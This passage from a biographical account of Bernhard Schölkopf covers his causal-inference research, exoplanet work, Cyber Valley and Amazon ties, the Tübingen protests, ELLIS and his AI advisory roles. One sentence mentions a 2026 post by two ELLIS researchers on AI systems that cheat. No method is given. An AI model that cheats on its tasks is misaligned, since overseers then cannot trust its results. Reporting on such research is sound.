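The best-known exception is a straight line with Gaussian cause and noise, which fits equally well in both directions. The method also assumes that X and Y have no common cause and do not influence each other in a loop, and that the way the data were gathered did not create the correlation.

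Mooij, Peters and colleagues, including Schölkopf, tested this in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014) on 100 real pairs from 37 data sets in fields such as meteorology, medicine and economics. The additive-noise method got 63 ± 10% of the directions right, compared with 50% for guessing. It was one of the best methods overall, but the team wrote that statistically significant conclusions would need more data. Earlier tests had looked better because they were small. *Score-based Causal Learning in Additive Noise Models* (2013) reports a related method that got seven of the first eight pairs right, but only 66% of a later collection of 81. It is remarkable that two columns of numbers contain any information about which causes which, but a method that is wrong about a third of the time is too unreliable for choosing medical treatments.

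### The new institute

In 2011 the Max Planck Society turned its institute for metals research in Stuttgart into the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, with a second site in Tübingen. The new institute studies how natural and artificial systems perceive, learn and act. Schölkopf was one of its founding directors, along with the computer vision researcher Michael Black, and brought his department over from the Institute for Biological Cybernetics.

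Founding an institute left Schölkopf little time for research. When the organizers of the Neural Information Processing Systems conference, one of the largest in the field, invited him to give a prestigious lecture, he recalls, he and his colleague Dominik Janzing spent a week of November 2011 in a holiday house in the Black Forest, working full time on the ideas he wanted to present. He passed up a meeting with Google's co-founder Larry Page. Pearl watched a video of the lecture and wrote to him, "A miracle." A leading conference "narrowly accepted" the resulting paper in 2012.

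### Causal and anticausal learning

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) starts from the assumption that the mechanism that turns a cause into an effect carries no information about how the cause is distributed. For example, Austria and Switzerland have weather stations at different altitudes, but temperature should fall with altitude in much the same way in both countries. In symbols, P(cause) and P(effect | cause) are independent, so one can change while the other stays the same. P(effect) and P(cause | effect) are usually not independent in this way, because both depend on the mechanism and on the distribution of the cause.

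This affects semi-supervised learning, in which a program has a few labelled examples and many unlabelled inputs. The unlabelled inputs X improve its estimate of P(X), but it needs P(Y | X) to predict the label Y. Whether a better estimate of P(X) helps it estimate P(Y | X) depends on whether X causes Y or Y causes X.

If X is the cause, the extra inputs should be useless. The altitudes of a thousand more weather stations, without their temperatures, show how high the stations are but not how temperature depends on altitude. If X is the effect, the extra inputs can help. The intention to write a 7 causes the image of a 7, so a program that reads handwritten digits predicts a cause from its effect. Unlabelled images of digits form clusters, roughly one for each digit. A few labels may be enough to identify the digit in each cluster, and the program can then place the boundaries between digits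 in the gaps between clusters.

Schölkopf and his colleagues tested the prediction on results other researchers had published. They classed each data set as causal, as anticausal or confounded (where the target causes some of the inputs or shares a cause with them), or as unclear. The clearest evidence came from 31 regression problems, in which the target is a number. Unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven anticausal data sets, with a p-value of 0.0156, but usually brought little improvement on the nine causal ones, with a p-value of 0.6523. In a second comparison, with 26 classification data sets, unlabelled data helped on several of the anticausal or confounded sets but made no significant difference on the three causal ones.

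With seven data sets, 0.0156 is the lowest value that a two-sided version of the test can give, so the anticausal result could hardly have been stronger. The causal result is weaker, because nine data sets are too few to show that unlabelled data have no effect, and the team described its own sorting as subjective, although it sorted the regression problems before the analysis. The theory also leaves room for unlabelled data to help when X is the cause. With limited data, a program has to trade accuracy on some inputs for accuracy on others, and extra inputs can indicate where most cases lie.

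By the same reasoning, a rule that predicts effect from cause should still hold when the distribution of the cause changes, although a program may need to refit it if it had few examples like the new cases. Schölkopf later applied the idea to credit scores. People can raise their score by paying off debt, which probably makes them more likely to repay a loan, or by moving to a richer neighbourhood, which probably does not. A score that uses only causes of repayment would be harder to game.

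### Half-sibling regression

The third result uses a known causal structure to remove errors from measurements. NASA's Kepler space telescope observed about 150,000 stars for four years to detect the slight dimming when a planet passes in front of its star. For a planet like Earth, the dip is less than one part in 10,000, lasts less than half a day and comes once a year. Kepler's measurement errors were often larger than this dip. If the camera moved by a hundredth of a pixel, the recorded brightness changed, because some pixels are more sensitive than others.

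Working with astronomers at New York University, Schölkopf noticed that stars light years apart showed the same fluctuations. The stars could not be influencing one another, so the fluctuations had to come from the telescope. Schölkopf, Hogg and colleagues (2015), in *Removing systematic errors for exoplanet search via latent causes*, turned this into a method, and a journal article followed, Schölkopf, Hogg and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling Confounding by Half-Sibling Regression*. Let Q be the star's true signal, N the state of the instrument, Y the recorded brightness and X the recorded brightness of many other stars. The estimate of the signal is

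Q̂ = Y − E[Y | X],

where E[Y | X] is the best prediction of Y from the other stars. The name comes from the fact that X and Y share one parent, the instrument. The method recovers Q exactly, up to a constant, under three assumptions:

- The instrument's error adds to the signal: Y = Q + f(N).
- The other stars carry no information about this star's signal, so Q is independent of X.
- The other stars contain enough information to predict the error f(N) perfectly.

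The proof takes two lines. The other stars carry no information about Q, so the best prediction of Q from them is its average, E[Q]. f(N) can be recovered exactly from them, so E[Y | X] = E[Q] + f(N), and subtracting this from Y leaves Q − E[Q].

Suppose a star has an average brightness of 1,000. At some moment the instrument adds 5 and a planet blocks 1, so the telescope records 1,004. The other stars show the instrument's error but not the planet, so the brightness predicted from them is 1,005. Subtracting the prediction from the recorded value leaves −1, which is the dip caused by the planet.

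In practice, the third assumption holds only approximately. The mean squared error of Q̂ then equals the average variance of f(N) that remains once X is known. Using many stars helps because their individual signals average out, while the error they share does not.

For Kepler, the team predicted each pixel of a star from about 4,000 pixels belonging to some 150 other stars of similar brightness, which were on the same camera chip but far enough away to rule out stray light. On 1,000 stars, the method left less noise overall than NASA's standard correction, even though NASA's was built using a good deal of astronomical knowledge. Kernel regression did no better than a linear fit with a penalty on large weights. The method also removed some of the stars' real variation, because two stars can happen to brighten and fade together for a while, which violates the second assumption. This matters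 little for planet hunting, because two stars are very unlikely to have transits at the same time.

Schölkopf and his colleagues acknowledged that the method resembled corrections used in genetics. Their contribution was mainly to show when it works. Researchers have since adapted it to other instruments. *Half-sibling regression meets exoplanet imaging* (2022) uses it to remove a star's glare from direct images of planets, and *Towards personalized epigenomics* uses it to remove background from measurements of chemical marks on the proteins that package DNA.

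### K2-18b

By May 2013, two of the four wheels that kept Kepler pointing steadily had failed. NASA continued the mission with the remaining two under the name K2, and the errors became much larger. Schölkopf called this "a godsend for our method".

The planet search that followed used a method related to half-sibling regression. In *A systematic search for transiting planets in the K2 data* (2015), Foreman-Mackey, Montet, Schölkopf and colleagues warned that correcting the data before searching is "dangerous", because the correction can absorb part of the planet's dip. They used PCA to extract 150 trends shared by the stars and fitted these together with a possible transit. Among 21,703 targets they found 36 candidate planets around 31 stars. *Stellar and Planetary Properties of K2 Campaign 1 Candidates* (2015) confirmed 21 of the candidates as planets at the 99% confidence level. An independent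 search, *Planetary Candidates from the First Year of the K2 Mission* (2015), found 29 of the same candidates and 19 more in the same range of orbital periods. The additional candidates tended to have shallower dips, so the joint fit had missed some of the small planets it was meant to catch.

One of the 21 was K2-18b, which has about 8.6 times Earth's mass and receives a similar amount of starlight to Earth. In 2019 two teams using the Hubble telescope reported water vapour in its atmosphere. Schölkopf described this as the first such discovery for a planet in the habitable zone, where liquid water could exist.

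Later observations contradicted the report. Hubble had seen light missing at about 1.4 micrometres, a wavelength that both water and methane absorb, and by 2021 some modellers were arguing that methane was the likelier explanation. The James Webb Space Telescope, which covers a much wider range of wavelengths, then found methane but no water vapour. *A water-rich interior in the temperate sub-Neptune K2-18 b* (Hu, Bello-Arufe and colleagues, 2025) added four more transits and again detected no water vapour. *The Atmospheric Composition of Sub-Neptune K2-18b and Implications for its Formation* (Fernández-Rodríguez, Morello and colleagues, 2025) analysed the first Webb data in 12 different ways and found methane every time.

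The planet may still contain a lot of water. Hu and colleagues argue that it does, either in a thick envelope or in an ocean under a thin atmosphere, and that the vapour condenses below the heights Webb can observe. Fernández-Rodríguez and colleagues think it more likely that the planet formed with little water under a hydrogen atmosphere. Schölkopf's work contributed to the planet's discovery, which doesn't depend on how much water it contains.

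### Causal representation learning and large models

In all three results, somebody had already chosen the variables, such as altitude and temperature or the brightness of particular stars. A robot's camera supplies only pixels, and no single pixel is a meaningful cause. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021), Schölkopf, Yoshua Bengio (a pioneer of deep learning) and five colleagues set out a programme for building systems that discover high-level variables, such as objects and their positions, and the causal relations between them from low-level data.

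The hope is that such a system would adapt quickly. If the world consists of separate mechanisms, most changes should affect only a few of them. When the lighting changes, a robot could update its model of light and keep its model of cups. As Schölkopf put it, "We can pick up one object, but not half an object," so interventions may also help to find the variables.

Any method for finding hidden variables needs further assumptions, or data from interventions or changing conditions, because passive observation alone is not enough. For example, if two hidden variables are independent and Gaussian with equal variance, rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new variables that are also independent and Gaussian, so no one can tell from the data which pair is the real one. Francesco Locatello, Schölkopf and others proved a general version of this in 2019.

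Meanwhile, large models have come to generalize widely without explicit causal structure. OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images without a causal graph, recognized objects in sketches and cartoons far better than networks trained only on ImageNet photographs. Language models trained largely to predict the next word answer questions about causes and plan experiments. If enough varied data produces robust models, explicit causal structure may be unnecessary.

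Schölkopf gives two replies in his writings. The first is that much of this success comes from training on cases that would otherwise be new. A model trained on images of cows on beaches no longer faces a distribution shift when given another. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen accept that huge data sets explain much of the progress, but write that "all bets are off" once a problem really violates the assumption of a single distribution. The second reply is that observational data, however plentiful, can fit several causal structures equally well, as with the two genes.

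The second argument is correct but applies less well to language models than it first seems. Their training text describes many experiments and their outcomes, and a model that acts as an agent can run experiments itself. Whether they reason well about causes therefore has to be tested. In 2023 Zhijing Jin, Schölkopf and colleagues described correlations among variables to 17 language models and asked which causal conclusions followed. The models did little better than guessing. Extra training on such questions helped, but the gains largely disappeared when the researchers renamed the variables or rephrased the questions. Those models are several generations old, so the test is weak evidence about current ones. The objection seems strongest for tasks with abundant and varied data, and weakest in fields such as medicine, where data are scarce and the question is usually what a treatment would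 change.

### Prizes

Most of the major prizes Schölkopf received in these years were for kernel methods or machine learning as a whole. The Royal Society gave him its 2014 Milner Award for kernel machines.

In 2018 Schölkopf received the Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz Prize, the most important research prize in Germany, for his work in machine learning, which covers both kernels and causality. The German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main funder of university research, awards the prize across all disciplines, and scientists cannot apply for it themselves. Winners receive up to 2.5 million euros to spend on research of their choice over up to seven years. The money gives university professors nearly the freedom that Schölkopf already had as a Max Planck director, so it probably changed his working conditions less than those of most winners. The prize perhaps mattered more to him as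 recognition from scientists outside computer science. In the same year, the American Statistical Association gave Schölkopf, Janzing and Jonas Peters an award specifically for causality for their textbook *Elements of Causal Inference*.

Schölkopf won the 2019 Körber European Science Prize, worth one million euros. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems reported that the prize honoured mathematical methods that had helped AI "reach its most recent heights", above all SVMs. He planned to spend the money on causal inference and on workshops to promote ELLIS.

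He shared the BBVA Foundation's 2020 Frontiers of Knowledge Award with Guyon and Vapnik. The committee honored the three for their "fundamental contributions to machine learning", according to Cyber Valley's *Frontiers of Knowledge Award for Bernhard Schölkopf*.

Schölkopf shared the 2022 Allen Newell Award with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Two American societies, the ACM and the AAAI, give the award for work that ranges widely across computer science or connects the field with other disciplines. In its announcement, *Bernhard Schölkopf receives the 2022 ACM* (2023), the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems credited his "groundbreaking research in the field of artificial intelligence" and said he was the first Max Planck scientist to win.

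## Amazon, Cyber Valley, ELLIS and his public positions on AI, 2016–2026

By the time Schölkopf was collecting prizes for kernel methods, his field had become valuable to companies, the largest of which were American. In *Don’t chase after the Americans*, a late 2023 interview with the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, he said that the best graduates of German universities used to aim for a career in science, but many now wanted to join "one of the top industrial labs". Several of his own former students had done so. He argued that a region that wants to attract such people needs academic research, industrial laboratories and start-ups in one place.

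### Cyber Valley and its money

In December 2016, Schölkopf helped to found Cyber Valley, an AI research consortium of public institutions and companies in the Stuttgart and Tübingen region. Its first public partners were the state of Baden-Württemberg, the Max Planck Society and the universities of Stuttgart and Tübingen. The first industrial partners were BMW, Bosch, Daimler, Porsche, the engineering firm IAV and the car-parts maker ZF Friedrichshafen. Amazon joined in 2017, and Fraunhofer, a German applied research organisation, in 2019. The partners wanted to set up research groups, train young researchers and make it easier to start companies.

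Each company was to contribute €1.25 million to the research groups, according to the Max Planck Society's *Amazon wants to join Cyber Valley*. For seven companies, that comes to €8.75 million over several years. Some gave more, including Bosch, which endowed a professorship with €5.5 million, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems reported. By January 2022, the state government had approved far more, with €180 million for new buildings on the Tübingen campus alone, according to idw (2022).

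### A part-time post at Amazon

On 23 October 2017 Amazon and the Max Planck Society announced that Amazon would open a research centre next to Schölkopf's institute. He and his fellow director Michael Black would help lead it as "Distinguished Amazon Scholars" while keeping their Max Planck posts. Schölkopf's CV lists him as "Amazon Distinguished Scientist / VP (part-time)" from 2017 to 2023. He continued to run his department in Tübingen throughout that period.

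Amazon (2017) said one use for his causal research was predicting how customers react to automated decisions, such as the order of search results. A product at the top of the page sells better partly because it is at the top, so past sales alone do not show how it would sell further down. Moving the product is an intervention, and predicting the effect is a problem in causal inference.

Besides its contribution to Cyber Valley, Amazon planned to create 100 highly skilled jobs in Tübingen within five years. It also promised €420,000 a year for research by doctoral students and postdocs at the institute.

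The centre was originally meant to improve Amazon's products, including its voice assistant Alexa, by using AI on visual data. In November 2019 Amazon added a "Lablet", a group whose members would choose their own topics in areas such as causality, fairness and privacy, and would try to publish their papers, code and data (Amazon, 2019). Schölkopf became the group's scientific adviser. He said its research was "curiosity-driven instead of aiming at incrementally improving products and applications".

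In 2022 Amazon and the Max Planck Society set up a joint Science Hub, initially for five years. Amazon provided nearly €700,000 in the first year. According to the Max Planck Society, the first projects included six doctoral fellowships in causality. In one of them, causality experts from Amazon's cloud business would work with Schölkopf's department on combining separate data sets. The agreement allowed other Max Planck scientists to take part-time jobs at Amazon, as Schölkopf and Black had done. By then the company had a research facility next to the campus, and Black praised its "world-class" teams. He gave no head count, so it is unclear whether Amazon ever reached 100 jobs.

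### The protests in Tübingen

Many people in Tübingen opposed all of this. According to Berliner Gazette's *NoCyberValley*, a loose alliance of activists held its first rally, "Against the sell-out of the city, the university and the knowledge", on 6 July 2018. On 29 November about 200 people demonstrated, and students then occupied a university lecture hall into December. The European Students' Union resolution *BM75* backed the occupation as a protest against underfunding and prestige projects.

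The researchers were unprepared. Philipp Hennig, a professor of machine learning, arrived to give a lecture and took a few moments to realize that the banners had something to do with him. In Cyber Valley's *2018* (2026) he concedes that people in the town could hardly have known what the researchers were doing, because "we had never made an effort to tell them".

One objection was that the public would pay for the research and companies would profit from it. The German pacifist association DFG-VK made this objection most fully in *(Antimilitaristischer)Protest gegen KI-Forschungscluster in Tübingen* (2021), its account of the campaign. The known figures support the charge that most of the money was public. DFG-VK also feared that companies would patent the results and so take them out of public hands. The partners had kept their contracts secret, so DFG-VK admitted that it could only guess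 at the terms of the cooperation.

Another objection was that Cyber Valley's research could have military uses. DFG-VK accepted that nobody there was designing weapons, but it argued that Tübingen specialized in machine vision, and that software which lets a car interpret its surroundings can do the same for a drone. Daimler and ZF Friedrichshafen also supplied military vehicles or parts for them. The activists therefore wanted to extend the university's civil clause, a commitment to civilian research, to the whole technology park. They pointed out that some Cyber Valley researchers had worked on a project with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services.

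That project does not show that anyone turned Tübingen research into a weapon. The activists had better evidence in a German army position paper on AI, which described the latest civilian research as key to affordable military systems. When people raised worries about the dangers of AI, Boris Palmer, the mayor, replied that it was better to do the research oneself than to leave it to the Chinese. His argument supports doing AI research in Tübingen but does not explain why that research could not have had a civil clause.

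DFG-VK criticized Schölkopf personally, complaining that both the German state and Amazon were paying him and Black. Such an arrangement can create a conflict of interest, because a director is supposed to choose research topics freely and Amazon had a commercial interest in some of his. But he had been working on causality for years before Amazon hired him, and his Max Planck post made him less dependent on company money than most professors. Amazon had also announced the arrangement from the start. The stronger worry is probably about younger researchers, whose fellowships Amazon was paying for.

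In 2019 the dispute came to centre on the land for Amazon's building. The University of Tübingen's rector, Bernd Engler, urged the city to agree. He argued in the university's *Entscheidung für den Forschungsstandort notwendig* (2019) that Tübingen was growing as a centre for AI but still well behind the best in the world. Opponents objected to Amazon's low taxes and wages, its market power, and its work for the CIA and American police forces. Some also feared that new jobs would make housing scarcer.

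On 14 November the city council approved the sale, with 22 of its 41 voting members in favour. A developer bought the land and was to put up the building and lease it to Amazon. Police removed protesters from the chamber, and a court later fined one of them €1,500 for trespass. In his new year's speech, *Neujahrsrede von Oberbürgermeister Boris Palmer* (2020), Palmer said that the city had never before needed police to secure a vote. He also cited a newspaper poll in which 74% opposed Amazon's arrival.

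Palmer called the criticism of Amazon's business practices undeniably correct, but argued that a refusal in Tübingen would change none of them, since finance ministers decide what Amazon pays in tax, and would only damage Cyber Valley. On housing, he compared the 100 planned jobs with the nearly 10,000 the city had gained in a decade. He noted that a Bosch AI centre with 700 planned jobs had met little criticism, and concluded that the quarrel was about Amazon itself. His conclusion fits the land dispute better than the 2018 protests, which were about industry's influence on science more generally.

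The most lasting concession was a Public Advisory Board, which examines the ethical and social implications of proposals from Cyber Valley research groups. The state's science minister appointed its members, according to the University of Tübingen's *Prof. Dr. Regina Ammicht Quinn elected Spokesperson of the Advisory Board* (2019). Ammicht Quinn, an ethicist, says the board made recommendations and did not see itself as "a moral control body". The board gave outsiders some view of the research, but not of the contracts, which DFG-VK says were still secret two years later.

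### ELLIS and its institute in Tübingen

ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, is a network of AI researchers that Schölkopf helped to found in 2018. Its founders warned politicians about competition from the United States and China. Schölkopf wanted to connect Europe's strong research centres, such as those around Cambridge and at ETH Zürich. Students in the ELLIS doctoral programme, which started in 2020, can have supervisors in two countries. Schölkopf told Leopoldina that America did not offer this in the same way. By January 2022 ELLIS had 34 research units in 20 countries. He was its president until 2024.

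A network of existing groups creates few new jobs, so ELLIS also planned its own institutes. The first is in Tübingen. In January 2022 the foundation of Hans-Werner Hector, a co-founder of the software company SAP, agreed to give it €100 million over ten years. The state added €25 million and agreed to provide premises and administration. Hector's support was partly due to Schölkopf personally. Schölkopf had received the Hector Science Award in 2019 and thanked Hector for the chance to discuss at length how machines that learn from observations were changing science.

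The institute started on 1 July 2023 with Schölkopf as scientific director. It planned to recruit up to 15 group leaders, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *First Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen gGmbH* (2023). If it fills all 15 posts, the Hector money would be about €670,000 a year for each group, which would pay for a leader and a small team.

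Two of the groups work on AI safety. Jonas Geiping, one of the first four group leaders, came from the University of Maryland in October 2023. His research includes how to design secure and private machine learning systems. Maksym Andriushchenko works on safety and alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend. In April 2026 the two wrote a post for the ELLIS Institute Tübingen on AI systems that cheat, and in June Andriushchenko wrote one on the limits of using AI to improve AI. Schölkopf directs the institute where they work, but his own department studies machine learning and causality.

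### Europe's options, Kyutai and KE:SAI

The Leopoldina interviewer asked whether Europe could compete with American companies able to spend billions on training a model. Schölkopf saw three possibilities. Europeans could train their own models from scratch, but no university or Max Planck institute had the computing power. They could train an existing model further for particular problems, or use OpenAI's or Google's models through an interface. He said that Europe should make sure innovation happened there too, and "not just chase after the Americans", but he did not choose among the three options.

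Using or adapting somebody else's model leaves Europe dependent on whoever made it. The kind of European innovation Schölkopf wanted therefore needs either much more money than universities have or methods that use less computing power. He has been involved in attempts at both.

Schölkopf joined the scientific committee of Kyutai, a non-profit laboratory in Paris, when it launched in 2023, according to Cyber Valley's *Launch of Europe’s independent AI research lab*. Kyutai does open research on large models that work with text, sound and images. Its original funding came from the French telecoms group iliad, the shipping company CMA CGM, and the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, the American former head of Google, and his wife Wendy.

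On 20 May 2026 Kyutai and the ELLIS Institute launched a joint non-profit laboratory, KE:SAI (Kyutai ELLIS Scalable Autonomous Intelligence), with offices in Tübingen and Paris. Schölkopf is one of its five founders, and the Tübingen professor Andreas Geiger runs it. KE:SAI works on AI for robots, cars and other machines that act in the real world. Its researchers are developing world models, which predict how a scene will change and what an action will do. A robot can practise in such a model instead of on a real street or in a real factory, where mistakes are expensive. The researchers hope to keep the models compact so that training takes less data and computing power.

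The first goal is a complete set of open software for self-driving cars, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Kyutai and ELLIS Tübingen launch KE:SAI* (2026). Kyutai is providing the initial funding. Making the software open addresses one of the complaints of 2018, because the results will not belong to a single company. It does not address the objection that software for cars may also be useful in drones, and it could make that problem worse, since it is hard to control who uses software that anyone can download.

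### What he has said about AI and its risks

Schölkopf told Leopoldina that he found it "absolutely fascinating" how well large language models work, and called them a distillation of humanity's written knowledge. He said that because talking to one is almost like talking to a person, people are tempted to credit it with properties it does not have. He warned against concluding that "the problem of intelligence is solved", or that anyone knows how these systems produce their answers.

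The interviewer had remarked that a child learns what a cat is from three examples, while a neural network needs millions. Schölkopf replied that the child may already know dogs and how their appearance changes with viewpoint and light, whereas machine learning methods "start from scratch for every problem". That was a fair description of older image classifiers, but it was already less true of large language models, which can often pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt. His warning about understanding does not depend on this point, because a system can be very capable without anyone knowing how it works.

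In 2019 he had described a more practical risk. In a German idw text about his Körber Prize, he imagines that somebody has pasted over a 30 km/h sign in a town to look like a 120 km/h sign. A self-driving car should tell from the context that it must ignore the sign. A program that only recognizes signs would read "120" and accelerate.

When Amazon announced the Lablet later that year, he said that AI should serve the public and that this required trust, which researchers could earn only by making AI "as transparent and understandable as possible". He also called for regular exchange with politicians and civil society. Two weeks earlier, police had cleared protesters from the council chamber, so he was speaking partly to people in Tübingen. At the opening of the ELLIS Institute he wanted research "anchored in European values", according to the Tübingen AI Center's *Europe's first ELLIS Institute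 is launched in Tübingen*. These short press-release statements reveal little about which rules he would want for AI.

Schölkopf was also a senior adviser for the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report and for the second, published in February 2026, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs contribute to the International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The report, commissioned by the British government and led by Yoshua Bengio, reviews the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and which technical measures might reduce them. Senior advisers give the writers expert advice, while Andriushchenko worked more directly on the text as one of three chapter leads, overseeing the sections on current and future capabilities.

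More than 100 experts, including Schölkopf, contributed to the 2026 edition. His participation shows that he thought the work worthwhile, but he may not agree with everything in the report. The report makes no policy recommendations, so his role in it is not evidence that he favours a particular law.

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly elected him to its new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel's 40 members, who include Bengio, were chosen from more than 2,600 applicants and serve for three years. They are to produce annual reports and shorter briefs on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, with the first report due in Geneva in July 2026. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Scientific Director Bernhard Schölkopf Joins UN Global AI Panel* (2026) describes him as representing Germany, but Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) reports that officials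 presented the members as independent experts. Military AI, which had worried the protesters in Tübingen, is outside the panel's remit, according to Ynetnews' *Ben-Gurion University professor recommended for UN global panel on artificial intelligence*.

### Honours in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Schölkopf received the Federal Order of Merit, which Germany awards for service to the country. That August, the Academy of Sciences and Literature in Mainz elected him a corresponding member.

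On 27 May 2026 the Royal Society (2026) announced that it had elected him a Fellow, along with more than 90 other researchers. It had given him its Milner Award in 2014, but a fellowship is for life and recognizes a scientist's work as a whole. According to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Bernhard Schölkopf Awarded Honorary Doctorate by Aalto University* (2026), the Finnish university chose him as one of seven people to receive honorary doctorates from its schools of technology that year, at a ceremony set for 12 June.

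In November 2026 Wolfram Weimer, the German government's commissioner for culture, announced Schölkopf's election to the Orden Pour le mérite for sciences and arts. King Friedrich Wilhelm IV of Prussia founded the order in the 19th century, and it has about 80 members, many of them Nobel laureates. Knauth (2026), in *Promi-News*, reported on 12 November that the order had also elected the physicist Anne L'Huillier and the novelist Christoph Ransmayr. The new members are due to receive their insignia in Berlin on 30 May 2027.
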